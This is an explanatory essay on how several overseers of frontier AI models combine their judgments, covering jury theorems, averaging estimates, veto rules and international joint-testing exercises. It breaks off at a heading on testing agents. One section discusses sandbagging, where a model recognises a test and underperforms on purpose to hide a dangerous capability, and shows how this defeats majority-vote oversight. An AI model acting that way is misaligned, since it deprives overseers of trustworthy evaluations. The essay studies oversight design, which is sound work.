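# Independence, information sharing and herding when several bodies judge whether a frontier AI model is safe

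## Who judges frontier AI models, and what their judgments consist of

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Since late 2023, outside bodies have also tested many of them, often before public release. These bodies are overseers, meaning that they are separate from the developer and test or judge its models.

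Several overseers can catch mistakes that any one of them would miss, provided they test a model in different ways and make different mistakes. If they all run the same test, or the rest copy the first to report, the group has in effect only one judgment. The outcome depends on where overseers get their evidence, what they tell each other and what they stand to lose by being wrong. Most of the theory comes from the study of juries, committees and markets, and it deals with idealised judges casting simple votes, whereas real overseers rarely cast anything like a vote.

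### The overseers in late 2026

The main civilian overseer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier, and CAISI had renegotiated their terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,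 includes no power to demand a model or block its release.

The US centre, CAISI, became CAISSI after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre has $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre had recently begun answering informally to the White House.

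Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a separate American scheme of classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary here too, and developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with any model that meets the standard before its first release to selected partners. The White House finished the framework for the scheme in August but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

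Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry. By its own account, it has over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill, which looked uncertain for 17 days in the autumn, after the White House asked developers to let American agencies test first. Money is less of a problem. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million in the October budget. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister was still offering companies the institute's evaluations in December, rather than requiring them.

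The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Act also lets the Commission fine a company and require it to restrict or withdraw its model.

The American and British institutes and the AI Office also belong to an international network of ten government bodies, whose other members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network now concentrates on the science of measurement. Members use it to agree on methods and run joint testing exercises, but it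 has no authority over developers.

Private evaluators, many of them nonprofits, also test models. SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish by itself. These evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. The Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit their access or do without them.

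Auditors are the newest judges of frontier models, and most have not started work. State laws will require some developers to have outside audits. Separately, six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such a pledge gives the auditor no power beyond what its client allows.

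This could change quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, though none is law.

### One model from test to release

SecureBio, for example, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, before the company released it on 17 November. It received several variants of the model with different safeguards switched on or off, including one with no biological safeguards. Four days after getting access, it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings.

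The most important finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio was testing a variant without the separate filters that check the model's conversations for biological danger, so the model had to refuse harmful requests by itself. Earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI supplied an updated variant on 6 November, which refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

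SecureBio's test results were a signal, meaning the private evidence that one overseer has about a model. A verdict is an overseer's stated conclusion about whether the model is safe enough. The same signal can support opposite verdicts. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so one reader could conclude that the early version was safe in the form the public would have used. Another could conclude that a model with only one working layer of defence was not fit to release.

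The developer made the deciding judgment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest on its own scale, and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI added what it called its strongest safeguards yet and released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which sets out the company's safety case, came out the same day. Outside testers published their results later. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 1 December, and SecureBio's summary is dated 2 December.

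So in three separate steps, several testers supplied signals, OpenAI judged the risk, and OpenAI decided to release the model. Developers usually take the last two steps themselves, but in the United States the government is now involved too. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). A month later CNBC's sources said that the White House was choosing who could use the newest models, while an official told CNBC that it does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues already treat approval before release as the administration's practice. The developer still formally makes the choice, but the White House probably has considerable influence over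 it.

### From a measurement to a verdict

Government testers have deliberately avoided saying whether a model is safe. The American and British AI safety institutes, as they were then called, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. On the first page of their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether any system "is safe or appropriate for release". They explained that they had limited time with an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards, that they measured capabilities in only a few domains, and that the size of a risk depends on many factors that such tests don't cover.

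This is more than legal caution. In that report, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, given ten tries at each. To judge from this result whether the model is safe, someone has to estimate how much more a determined attacker could get out of it with better tools and more time, what damage a person with that much help could do, and how well the safeguards would hold. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question.

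UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls part of this work risk modelling, which means tracing the path from a measured ability to a real harm. The institute wrote that evaluators need it to turn test results into assessments of risk. It aimed to set in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold, but thought the science too young for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe. The methods have since improved, but when two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber test in December 2026, the institute still described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on their abilities, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Overseers also disagree on the procedure. According to UK AISI, it was still an open question at the network's December 2025 meeting whether evaluations should use risk models.

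The "votes" in formal models of group judgment are therefore an idealisation. Overseers mostly produce percentages, transcripts and descriptions of flaws, which a developer, a minister or a customer turns into a yes or a no. The National Security Agency's designation of a model is closer to a vote, but it depends on whether the model crosses a threshold for capability, not safety. The idealisation is still useful because a release decision is close to binary, and an overseer's choice of whether to raise an alarm with the developer is binary too.

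### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose every model is in fact either safe or unsafe, and an overseer gives a verdict on 100 of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | 80 safe models | 20 unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "safe" | 72 correct | 5 false clearances |
| Verdict "unsafe" | 8 false alarms | 15 correct |

A false clearance is a verdict of "safe" on an unsafe model, and a false alarm is a verdict of "unsafe" on a safe one. Competence is the probability that a verdict is correct. In the table, 87 of the 100 verdicts are correct (72 + 15), so competence is 87%.

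That single figure obscures the fact that the overseer is right about 90% of the safe models but only 75% of the unsafe ones. An overseer who cleared every model without testing it would still score 80%, despite missing every unsafe model. The errors also differ in severity, since a false alarm delays a product, while a false clearance could, in the worst case, lead to mass casualties. It usually makes sense to ask about the two error rates separately.

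Suppose a second overseer has the same error rates. The two are independent if, given whether the model is in fact safe, knowing whether one erred doesn't help predict whether the other did. Each clears a quarter of the unsafe models, so if they are independent, both will clear a quarter of a quarter, or 1 in 16, which is about one of the 20 unsafe models in the table. If they always err on the same models, both will clear the same 5, and the second overseer adds nothing. This tendency to be wrong about the same models is called correlated error. It can arise even if the overseers never talk to each other, when several of them rely on common evidence, meaning the same test results, tools or developer documents.

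The definition of independence needs the words "given whether the model is in fact safe" because two good overseers will agree most of the time simply by both being right. With the error rates in the table, two fully independent overseers would give the same verdict on about 78 models out of 100. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't prove that one overseer copied the other or, by itself, that either is accurate.

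This independence differs from the everyday kind, which means freedom from pressure and conflicts of interest. Critics have the everyday kind in mind when they worry about CAISSI's ties to the White House or about auditors paid by the developer. Pressure and conflicts of interest can produce correlated errors, but two overseers with no financial conflicts can also make the same mistake if both trust the same flawed test.

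### Why overseers may never find out

Overseers of AI models get very little feedback on whether their judgments were right. A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns the next day whether it rained, and over a few years anyone can work out how good the forecasts are.

If an overseer raises an alarm and the developer responds, the version that caused the alarm never reaches the public. For example, OpenAI replaced the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, so nobody will learn what it would have done if released. This makes a false alarm almost impossible to expose. A disaster can reveal a false clearance, but the absence of a disaster proves little, because the model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, or other defences may have prevented harm. By the time anything happens, the developer may have changed or replaced the model.

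Attribution is difficult too. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, the prime minister said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, according to 10 Downing Street. Investigations were still under way, and his statement does not show which model the attackers used, let alone which overseer had cleared it. The number of cases is also a problem. Forty-odd evaluations would be a small sample even if someone could mark each one right or wrong, and outsiders cannot check findings that stay classified or unpublished.

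Measurements are easier to check than verdicts. Another laboratory can rerun a test, or find a month later that a model can do more than the first testers got it to do. But most of the theory depends on overseers' competence, and we mostly have to guess how competent real overseers are.

There are three competing views on how to organise the overseers' judgments. The first is to keep them separate, with each overseer testing and concluding alone, so that one body's mistake does not spread to the others. The second is pooling, or combining the overseers' evidence before anyone reaches a verdict, because each of them sees only part of what a model can do. The third is deference, where the other overseers adopt the strongest evaluator's verdict in place of their own, on the grounds that weaker judges may add more error than information.

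## The case for many separate judgments

Suppose three overseers each judge the same 100 models, and each is wrong about 30. If they are all wrong about the same 30, asking three is no better than asking one. But if no two are wrong about the same model, at least two are right every time, so the majority is always right. The overseers are equally accurate in both cases, and only the overlap between their mistakes differs.

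People who want overseers to test and conclude separately expect little overlap in what they find. This is plausible because a test's result depends heavily on how the tester runs it. In an early account of its methods, UK AISI describes trying to find out what a model can really do by rewording requests, giving it extra software, training it further on the task and breaking its safeguards. The institute thought it was still a long way from matching what a determined user could achieve. It also found that results could vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. Another team with different specialists and tools therefore has a decent chance of finding something the first team missed.

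Evaluators make this argument themselves. UK AISI saw "immense and compound value" in tackling the problem "from multiple angles and perspectives". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a similar case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that outside assessors who rerun a developer's test often find mistakes in how the developer ran or scored it, and that assessors who bring their own methods can offer "fresh perspectives on whether safety conclusions hold up under alternative evaluation strategies".

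Rerunning a test can't fix a flaw in its design. If a biology test measures textbook knowledge when the question is whether a model could help someone make a weapon, every laboratory that repeats it will get the same misleading answer. A different test might not have the same flaw. But the Frontier Model Forum also notes that results are hard to compare when assessors design their studies differently and have no common technical standards.

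### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority of jurors is more reliable than a single juror. His theorem deals with a yes-or-no question that has one correct answer, decided by an odd number of jurors to avoid ties. It assumes that the jurors err independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these conditions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

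Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. All three judges on a panel are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the different judges who could be the one in error. Adding these gives 0.784, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the general formula for n judges with competence p:

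P(n, p) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula gives these results:

| Number of judges | Majority is right if competence is 0.7 | Majority is right if competence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |

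Adding two judges to the panel of three with competence 0.7 shows why the theorem holds. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the original three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority with probability 0.189 × 0.49, or about 9.3%, and overturn a right one with probability 0.441 × 0.09, or about 4.0%. The difference of 5.3 points raises the panel's chance of being right from 78.4% to 83.7%.

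The same reasoning works for a panel of any size. Two extra judges are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, so adding them helps whenever p, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half. If p is 70%, the share of correct votes in a very large panel settles close to 70%, well above the half needed for a majority.

The theorem's conditions can be loosened somewhat. Arrhenius and Markström point out that large panels still approach certainty when the judges differ in competence, provided that their average competence stays above one half. However, adding a judge much weaker than the rest can make a small panel worse. They also show that judges do better than they would if independent when one tends to be right where another is wrong, as in the example of three overseers whose mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes overlap, for instance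 because they rely on the same evidence, the gain is smaller than the table suggests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of several doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Each test produces new information, whereas an extra juror only adds another opinion about the same witnesses. Overseers who run their own tests on an AI model are more like the doctors than the jurors, so their judgments are closer to independent. The entry adds, however, that something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, something about the model could mislead every overseer.

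Condorcet's calculation also leaves out the working time that extra judges need. Arrhenius and Markström consider a committee with a fixed total amount of working time, whose members each start with a 50% chance of being right and improve steadily as they study the question. If one judge would reach 80% by using all the time, three judges sharing it equally would each reach only 60%, and their majority would be right 64.8% of the time. In this model, three judges do better than one for every amount of total time only if each learns more than three times as fast as a single judge would, which would probably require them to help each other.

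A new overseer with its own staff and money doesn't divide an existing budget in this way. But several overseers do divide a limited resource if they compete for the same few biosecurity experts or the same two weeks of access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can do this kind of testing rigorously and securely.

### When more judges make the verdict worse

If each judge's competence is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right, because each extra pair is more likely to overturn a right verdict than to correct a wrong one. The right-hand column of the table shows that a single judge with a competence of 0.3 is right 30% of the time, while the majority of eleven such judges is right only 7.8% of the time.

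An overseer is unlikely to do worse than a coin toss on all models, but it could do well on most and badly on a particular kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about jurors, who may be right in most trials but usually wrong when a witness seems honest and is lying. In AI testing, the dishonest witness could be the model itself, if it recognises a test and performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI raised a related concern, that AI systems "might be manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks".

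Suppose that one model in ten hides a dangerous capability. Each overseer sees through the deception 30% of the time and is right about 75% of the other models. Its overall competence is then 70.5%, well above the 50% that Condorcet's theorem requires. But a panel of eleven, voting by majority, would be right about only 7.8% of the models that hide something. As the panel grew, it would become right about almost all the ordinary models and wrong about almost all the deceptive ones, so its accuracy would level off at 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result, in which a large group's accuracy is limited by the circumstances in which its members judge.

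Overseers therefore need to be right more than half the time on unsafe models and, separately, on safe ones. A hundred overseers that cleared every model without testing would always agree but never catch an unsafe one.

One remedy is for overseers to abstain when they aren't competent to judge. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models judges who first learn how reliable they are from feedback in practice rounds, then vote only if they are confident enough in their competence. This tends to remove weak judges from the final vote. But overseers of AI models rarely find out whether they were right, so they can't easily learn when to abstain. Developers might supply some of this feedback by planting known dangers in practice models.

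### Averaging estimates

Overseers usually produce measurements rather than votes, and another result applies directly to measurements. Suppose three overseers estimate what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a model could complete with good tools. Their estimates are 30, 45 and 60, and the true figure is 40. The average estimate is 45, which is 5 percentage points too high.

The diversity prediction theorem connects the error of this average with the errors of the individuals. It measures errors by their squares, so that large mistakes count for more and overestimates don't cancel underestimates:

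squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The individual errors are −10, 5 and 20. Their squares are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The estimates differ from their own average of 45 by −15, 0 and 15. The squares of these differences are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150, the variance. The average estimate has an error of 5, so its squared error is 25, which equals 175 − 150.

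The proof takes a few lines. Call an individual estimate x, the average of all the estimates c and the truth t. An individual's error can be split into two parts:

x − t = (x − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Averaging this over all the individuals removes the middle term, because the differences between the estimates and their average add up to zero. In the example, these differences are −15, 0 and 15. The average squared error of the individuals therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the theorem. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages. Machine-learning researchers call the result the ambiguity decomposition. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to AI forecasters and credits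 it to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994.

Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this one requires no assumptions about competence or independence, because it is an identity that holds for any set of numbers. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree.

It would be wrong to conclude that more disagreement is always better, because changing the estimates usually changes both terms on the right-hand side. These variations all have a true value of 40:

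| Estimates | Average squared error of individuals | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 45, 60 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 30, 30, 60 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 30, 45, 90 | 875 | 650 | 225 |

In the second row the middle overseer has become less accurate, but its mistake helps to balance the overestimate of 60, and the average is exactly right. In the third row the highest estimate has risen to 90. This raises the variance by 500 but the individual error by 700, so the average is worse. Added disagreement helps only if individual error rises by less than the variance. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off for groups of machine-learning models.

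Romaniega (2023) argues in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. If every individual error is zero, the error of the average must be zero too, but no amount of disagreement guarantees an accurate average. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the average will be more accurate than the best individual. In the third row, the average is off by 15, while the overseer who said 45 is off by only 5.

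Testers are also more likely to underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities than to overestimate them, because they may not have found the best way to use the model. Suppose three overseers estimate 20, 25 and 30 when the truth is 40. Their average squared error is about 242, and averaging the estimates reduces it only by their variance, about 17. The highest estimate is closer to the truth than the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the assumption that judges are right on average as the suspicious one when Condorcet's reasoning is extended to estimates. An official who receives several measurements of a dangerous capability should therefore probably start with the highest credible one, and use the average only if there is reason to think the errors go both ways.

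### Diverse teams and able teams

A more ambitious claim is that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. It comes from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who simulated simple programs searching for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each program could look ahead by three fixed distances and stopped when none of them led to a higher number. The next program then continued from there. Ten programs chosen at random did better as a team than the ten that were best individually. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives the usual explanation, that the best searchers tend to use similar methods and so get stuck in the same places, while a mixed group explores more widely.

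Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which assumes that no searcher ever makes a solution worse, that even the best searcher sometimes gets stuck, and that some other searcher can then always improve on its answer. It follows almost immediately that the full set of searchers beats any number of identical copies of the best one. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the theorem little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She reproduced the simulation's result but found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random team, and concluded that the simulation illustrated the benefits of randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a defence of Hong and Page, rejects most of her criticisms but finds considerable value in her point about randomness.

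The assumption that nobody makes a solution worse matters most for overseers. It is fairly realistic when testers are looking for ways around a model's safeguards. If one tester finds a successful attack, the others can try it, and it is still a real flaw even if they missed it. The assumption is unrealistic when testers judge whether a model is safe overall, because nobody can check the answer and a confident mistake can win people over. Hong and Page's work therefore gives some support to having varied teams search for flaws, but very little to counting their verdicts on overall safety.

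Ability still matters in such a search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises research in which diversity has mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, but less for solving difficult technical problems. Breaking a frontier model's safeguards is probably a difficult technical problem.

### Majority or veto

Keeping judgments separate leaves open what to do when they conflict. Suppose that three independent overseers each clear 20% of unsafe models and raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. The error rates of the group depend heavily on the rule for combining their verdicts:

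| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop release | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| The majority of three decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together can stop release | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If any objection stops release, an unsafe model gets through only when all three overseers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But all three must then clear a safe model, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, leaving a 27.1% chance of a false alarm. Majority rule is the only one of the three group rules that improves on both of a single overseer's error rates. It roughly halves the rate of false clearances and cuts false alarms by almost three quarters.

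The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to stop a safe one. If 20 of 100 models are unsafe, majority rule would release about two of the unsafe models and stop about two of the safe ones. Giving each overseer a veto would release almost none of the unsafe models but would stop about 22 safe ones. The veto prevents one unsafe release for every ten extra safe models it stops, so it is the better rule if releasing an unsafe model is more than ten times as harmful as stopping a safe one.

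That figure depends on how common unsafe models are. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, the veto produces about 250 extra false alarms for each false clearance it prevents. This might still be worthwhile for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would not be for a model whose worst failure is bad financial advice.

A false alarm is also much less disruptive if it leads to a repair instead of a ban. Even if the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been harmless in public use, SecureBio's alarm about it caused relatively little disruption, because OpenAI had an updated variant ready within a week. A developer that repairs whatever any tester reports in effect gives each tester a mild veto. If an objection could block a product for a year, the balance between false alarms and missed dangers would be different, and overseers might also become more reluctant to object.

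Majority rule has another weakness when overseers specialise, because it makes sense only if they have all answered the same question. If one body finds that a model gives dangerous help with biology, and two others clear the model after testing only its hacking skills, those clearances are no reason to overrule the first body's finding.

The veto also avoids the reversal in Condorcet's theorem. If each overseer has a 30% chance of detecting a hidden capability, at least one of three will detect it 65.7% of the time, and at least one of eleven 98% of the time. These figures hold only if the overseers' chances are independent, and a model that can fool one overseer may well fool the others in the same way. And if each of the eleven independently raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models, together they will stop 69% of safe models.

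## The case for pooling the evidence

Suppose one overseer finds that a model can help design a dangerous virus, but trusts its safeguards to stop anyone from getting that help. Another finds that the safeguards are easy to get around, but has no reason to think the model knows anything dangerous. Each could reasonably clear the model, so it could be released even if either of them had the power to veto it. Anyone who read both sets of results would see that people could get around the safeguards and use the model to help design the virus.

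Supporters of pooling want overseers to look at each other's work, because comparing two tests of the same model can expose mistakes in either one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, a rational decision-maker should never turn down free evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

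The invented overseer from earlier clears 72 of 80 safe models and 5 of 20 unsafe ones. Suppose an official decides which of these 100 models to release, and gains 1 point for each safe model released, loses 10 for each unsafe one released, and scores 0 for each one held back. With no evidence, the official does best to hold every model back, because releasing all 100 would score 80 − 200 = −120. With the overseer's results, the official can release the 77 models that passed and score 72 − 50 = 22.

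If a second, independent overseer with the same error rates also tests the models, both overseers will clear, on average, 64.8 safe models and 1.25 unsafe ones. Releasing only the models that both cleared scores 64.8 − 12.5 = 52.3. If the second overseer instead repeated the first one's test and made the same mistakes, the score would stay at 22. It could not fall, because an official who understands that the new results add nothing can ignore them.

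The general proof uses the same idea. Let s be the true state of the model, e the evidence the official might see, and a an action such as releasing the model. P(s, e) is the probability of that state and that evidence occurring together, and U(a, s) is the value of taking the action in that state. An official who sees the evidence can choose the best action for each e, which has an expected value of:

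sum over e of [ maximum over a of ( sum over s of P(s, e) × U(a, s) ) ]

An official who doesn't see the evidence has to choose one action for every e:

maximum over a of [ sum over e of ( sum over s of P(s, e) × U(a, s) ) ]

For any particular e, the best action given that e is at least as good as the single action chosen without evidence. Averaged over every e, the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence is therefore at least as large as the expected value of choosing without it. It is larger if some possible evidence would make another action strictly better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that picks the best tax scheme for each American state separately, which must do at least as well overall as the best single scheme for the whole country.

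### How far the theorem applies to overseers

The theorem is about expected results, so evidence can still mislead an official about a particular model. It also assumes that the evidence is free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses no time or money and means giving up no other opportunities. Overseers can't meet this condition exactly. SecureBio had only 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and report on it, and any time its staff had spent reading another tester's logs would have come out of those 18 days. The theorem further assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the outcomes. If a developer shows less to overseers who pass everything on, pooling could leave the official with less evidence.

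A more serious problem is that the official may misinterpret the evidence. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model loses 20 points instead of 10. One overseer's approval is no longer enough, because releasing the 77 models that passed would score 72 − 100 = −28. Approval from two independent overseers would be enough, because it would score 64.8 − 25 = 39.8. But if the second overseer only repeated the first one's test, and the official mistakenly believes the two are independent, the official will release all 77 models and lose 28 points. With only one overseer's results, the official would have released nothing and lost nothing. Good's theorem is about what decision-makers can expect given their own beliefs, so it doesn't protect an official who is wrong about where the evidence came from.

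Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. In their example, a clock has 60 possible hand positions and no markings, and you can read it only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is in fact odd. Looking misleads you in this way at every position, so anyone planning to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. The example depends on disputed claims about perception, and real test results probably rarely have this structure.

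The theorem also requires the decision-maker to have precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. This is a more realistic worry, because nobody can put an exact probability on a frontier model being unsafe.

None of these exceptions makes a good general case for keeping evidence from a decision-maker. But the theorem covers only what the decision-maker sees, and an official could read every overseer's results even if the overseers never spoke to each other. Overseers have reason to see each other's work because they make mistakes. The best-documented example comes from the international network's first joint exercise.

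### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to practise testing together, so they used public tests that were probably already too easy to separate the best models. Their specialists met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results, in percentages:

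| Institute | GSM8K at first | GSM8K after comparing work | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five points. To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and went through the transcripts together.

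They traced the gap to two technical details unrelated to mathematical ability. One was output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. The program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. The other was the limit on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model could write. A model that reaches this limit while still reasoning never gives its answer.

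Singapore's first score implied that the model failed about 10% of the problems, when the true figure was closer to 4%. A score of 89.9% doesn't look obviously wrong, so Singapore would have had little reason to look for a fault if it had worked alone. Averaging the three original scores would have given 93.7%, which would have reduced the error but not removed it.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer to see whether the model makes something up, had a different cause. The institutes wrote different prompts to find out how much the prompt mattered. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The model scored over nine points higher in the American institute's test than in Britain's.

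Nobody had made a mistake here. The lower scores show what the model does with little help, and the highest shows what it can do when someone works on improving the prompt. For a dangerous capability, an official would also want to know how much effort the highest score took. The comparison can't show which of the American changes mattered most, because the institute made them all at once.

The institutes could tell which gap came from an error only because they had each other's code, logs and notes on method. With the scores alone, they could have treated the GSM8K gap as a healthy difference of approach and left a wrong number in place. They could also have forced the SQuAD scores to agree, which would have thrown away useful information about how the model responds to better prompts.

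For the third test, the American institute ran a set of questions in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English. Other members suggested that native speakers could make the test fairer.

### Testing in ten languages

The network took up that suggestion in its next exercise, announced in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report it in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy and copyright, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

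Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated one language each. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes judged the same answers in languages they knew. The human judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

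A single institute could not easily have discovered how unreliable the AI judge was. It disagreed with the human judges on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Usually, when they disagreed, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge approved the answer, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

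Local knowledge also exposed flaws in the prompts. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. These findings are more convincing than small differences between languages, because the institutes based the results on only one run per language and few human judges.

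### Testing agents

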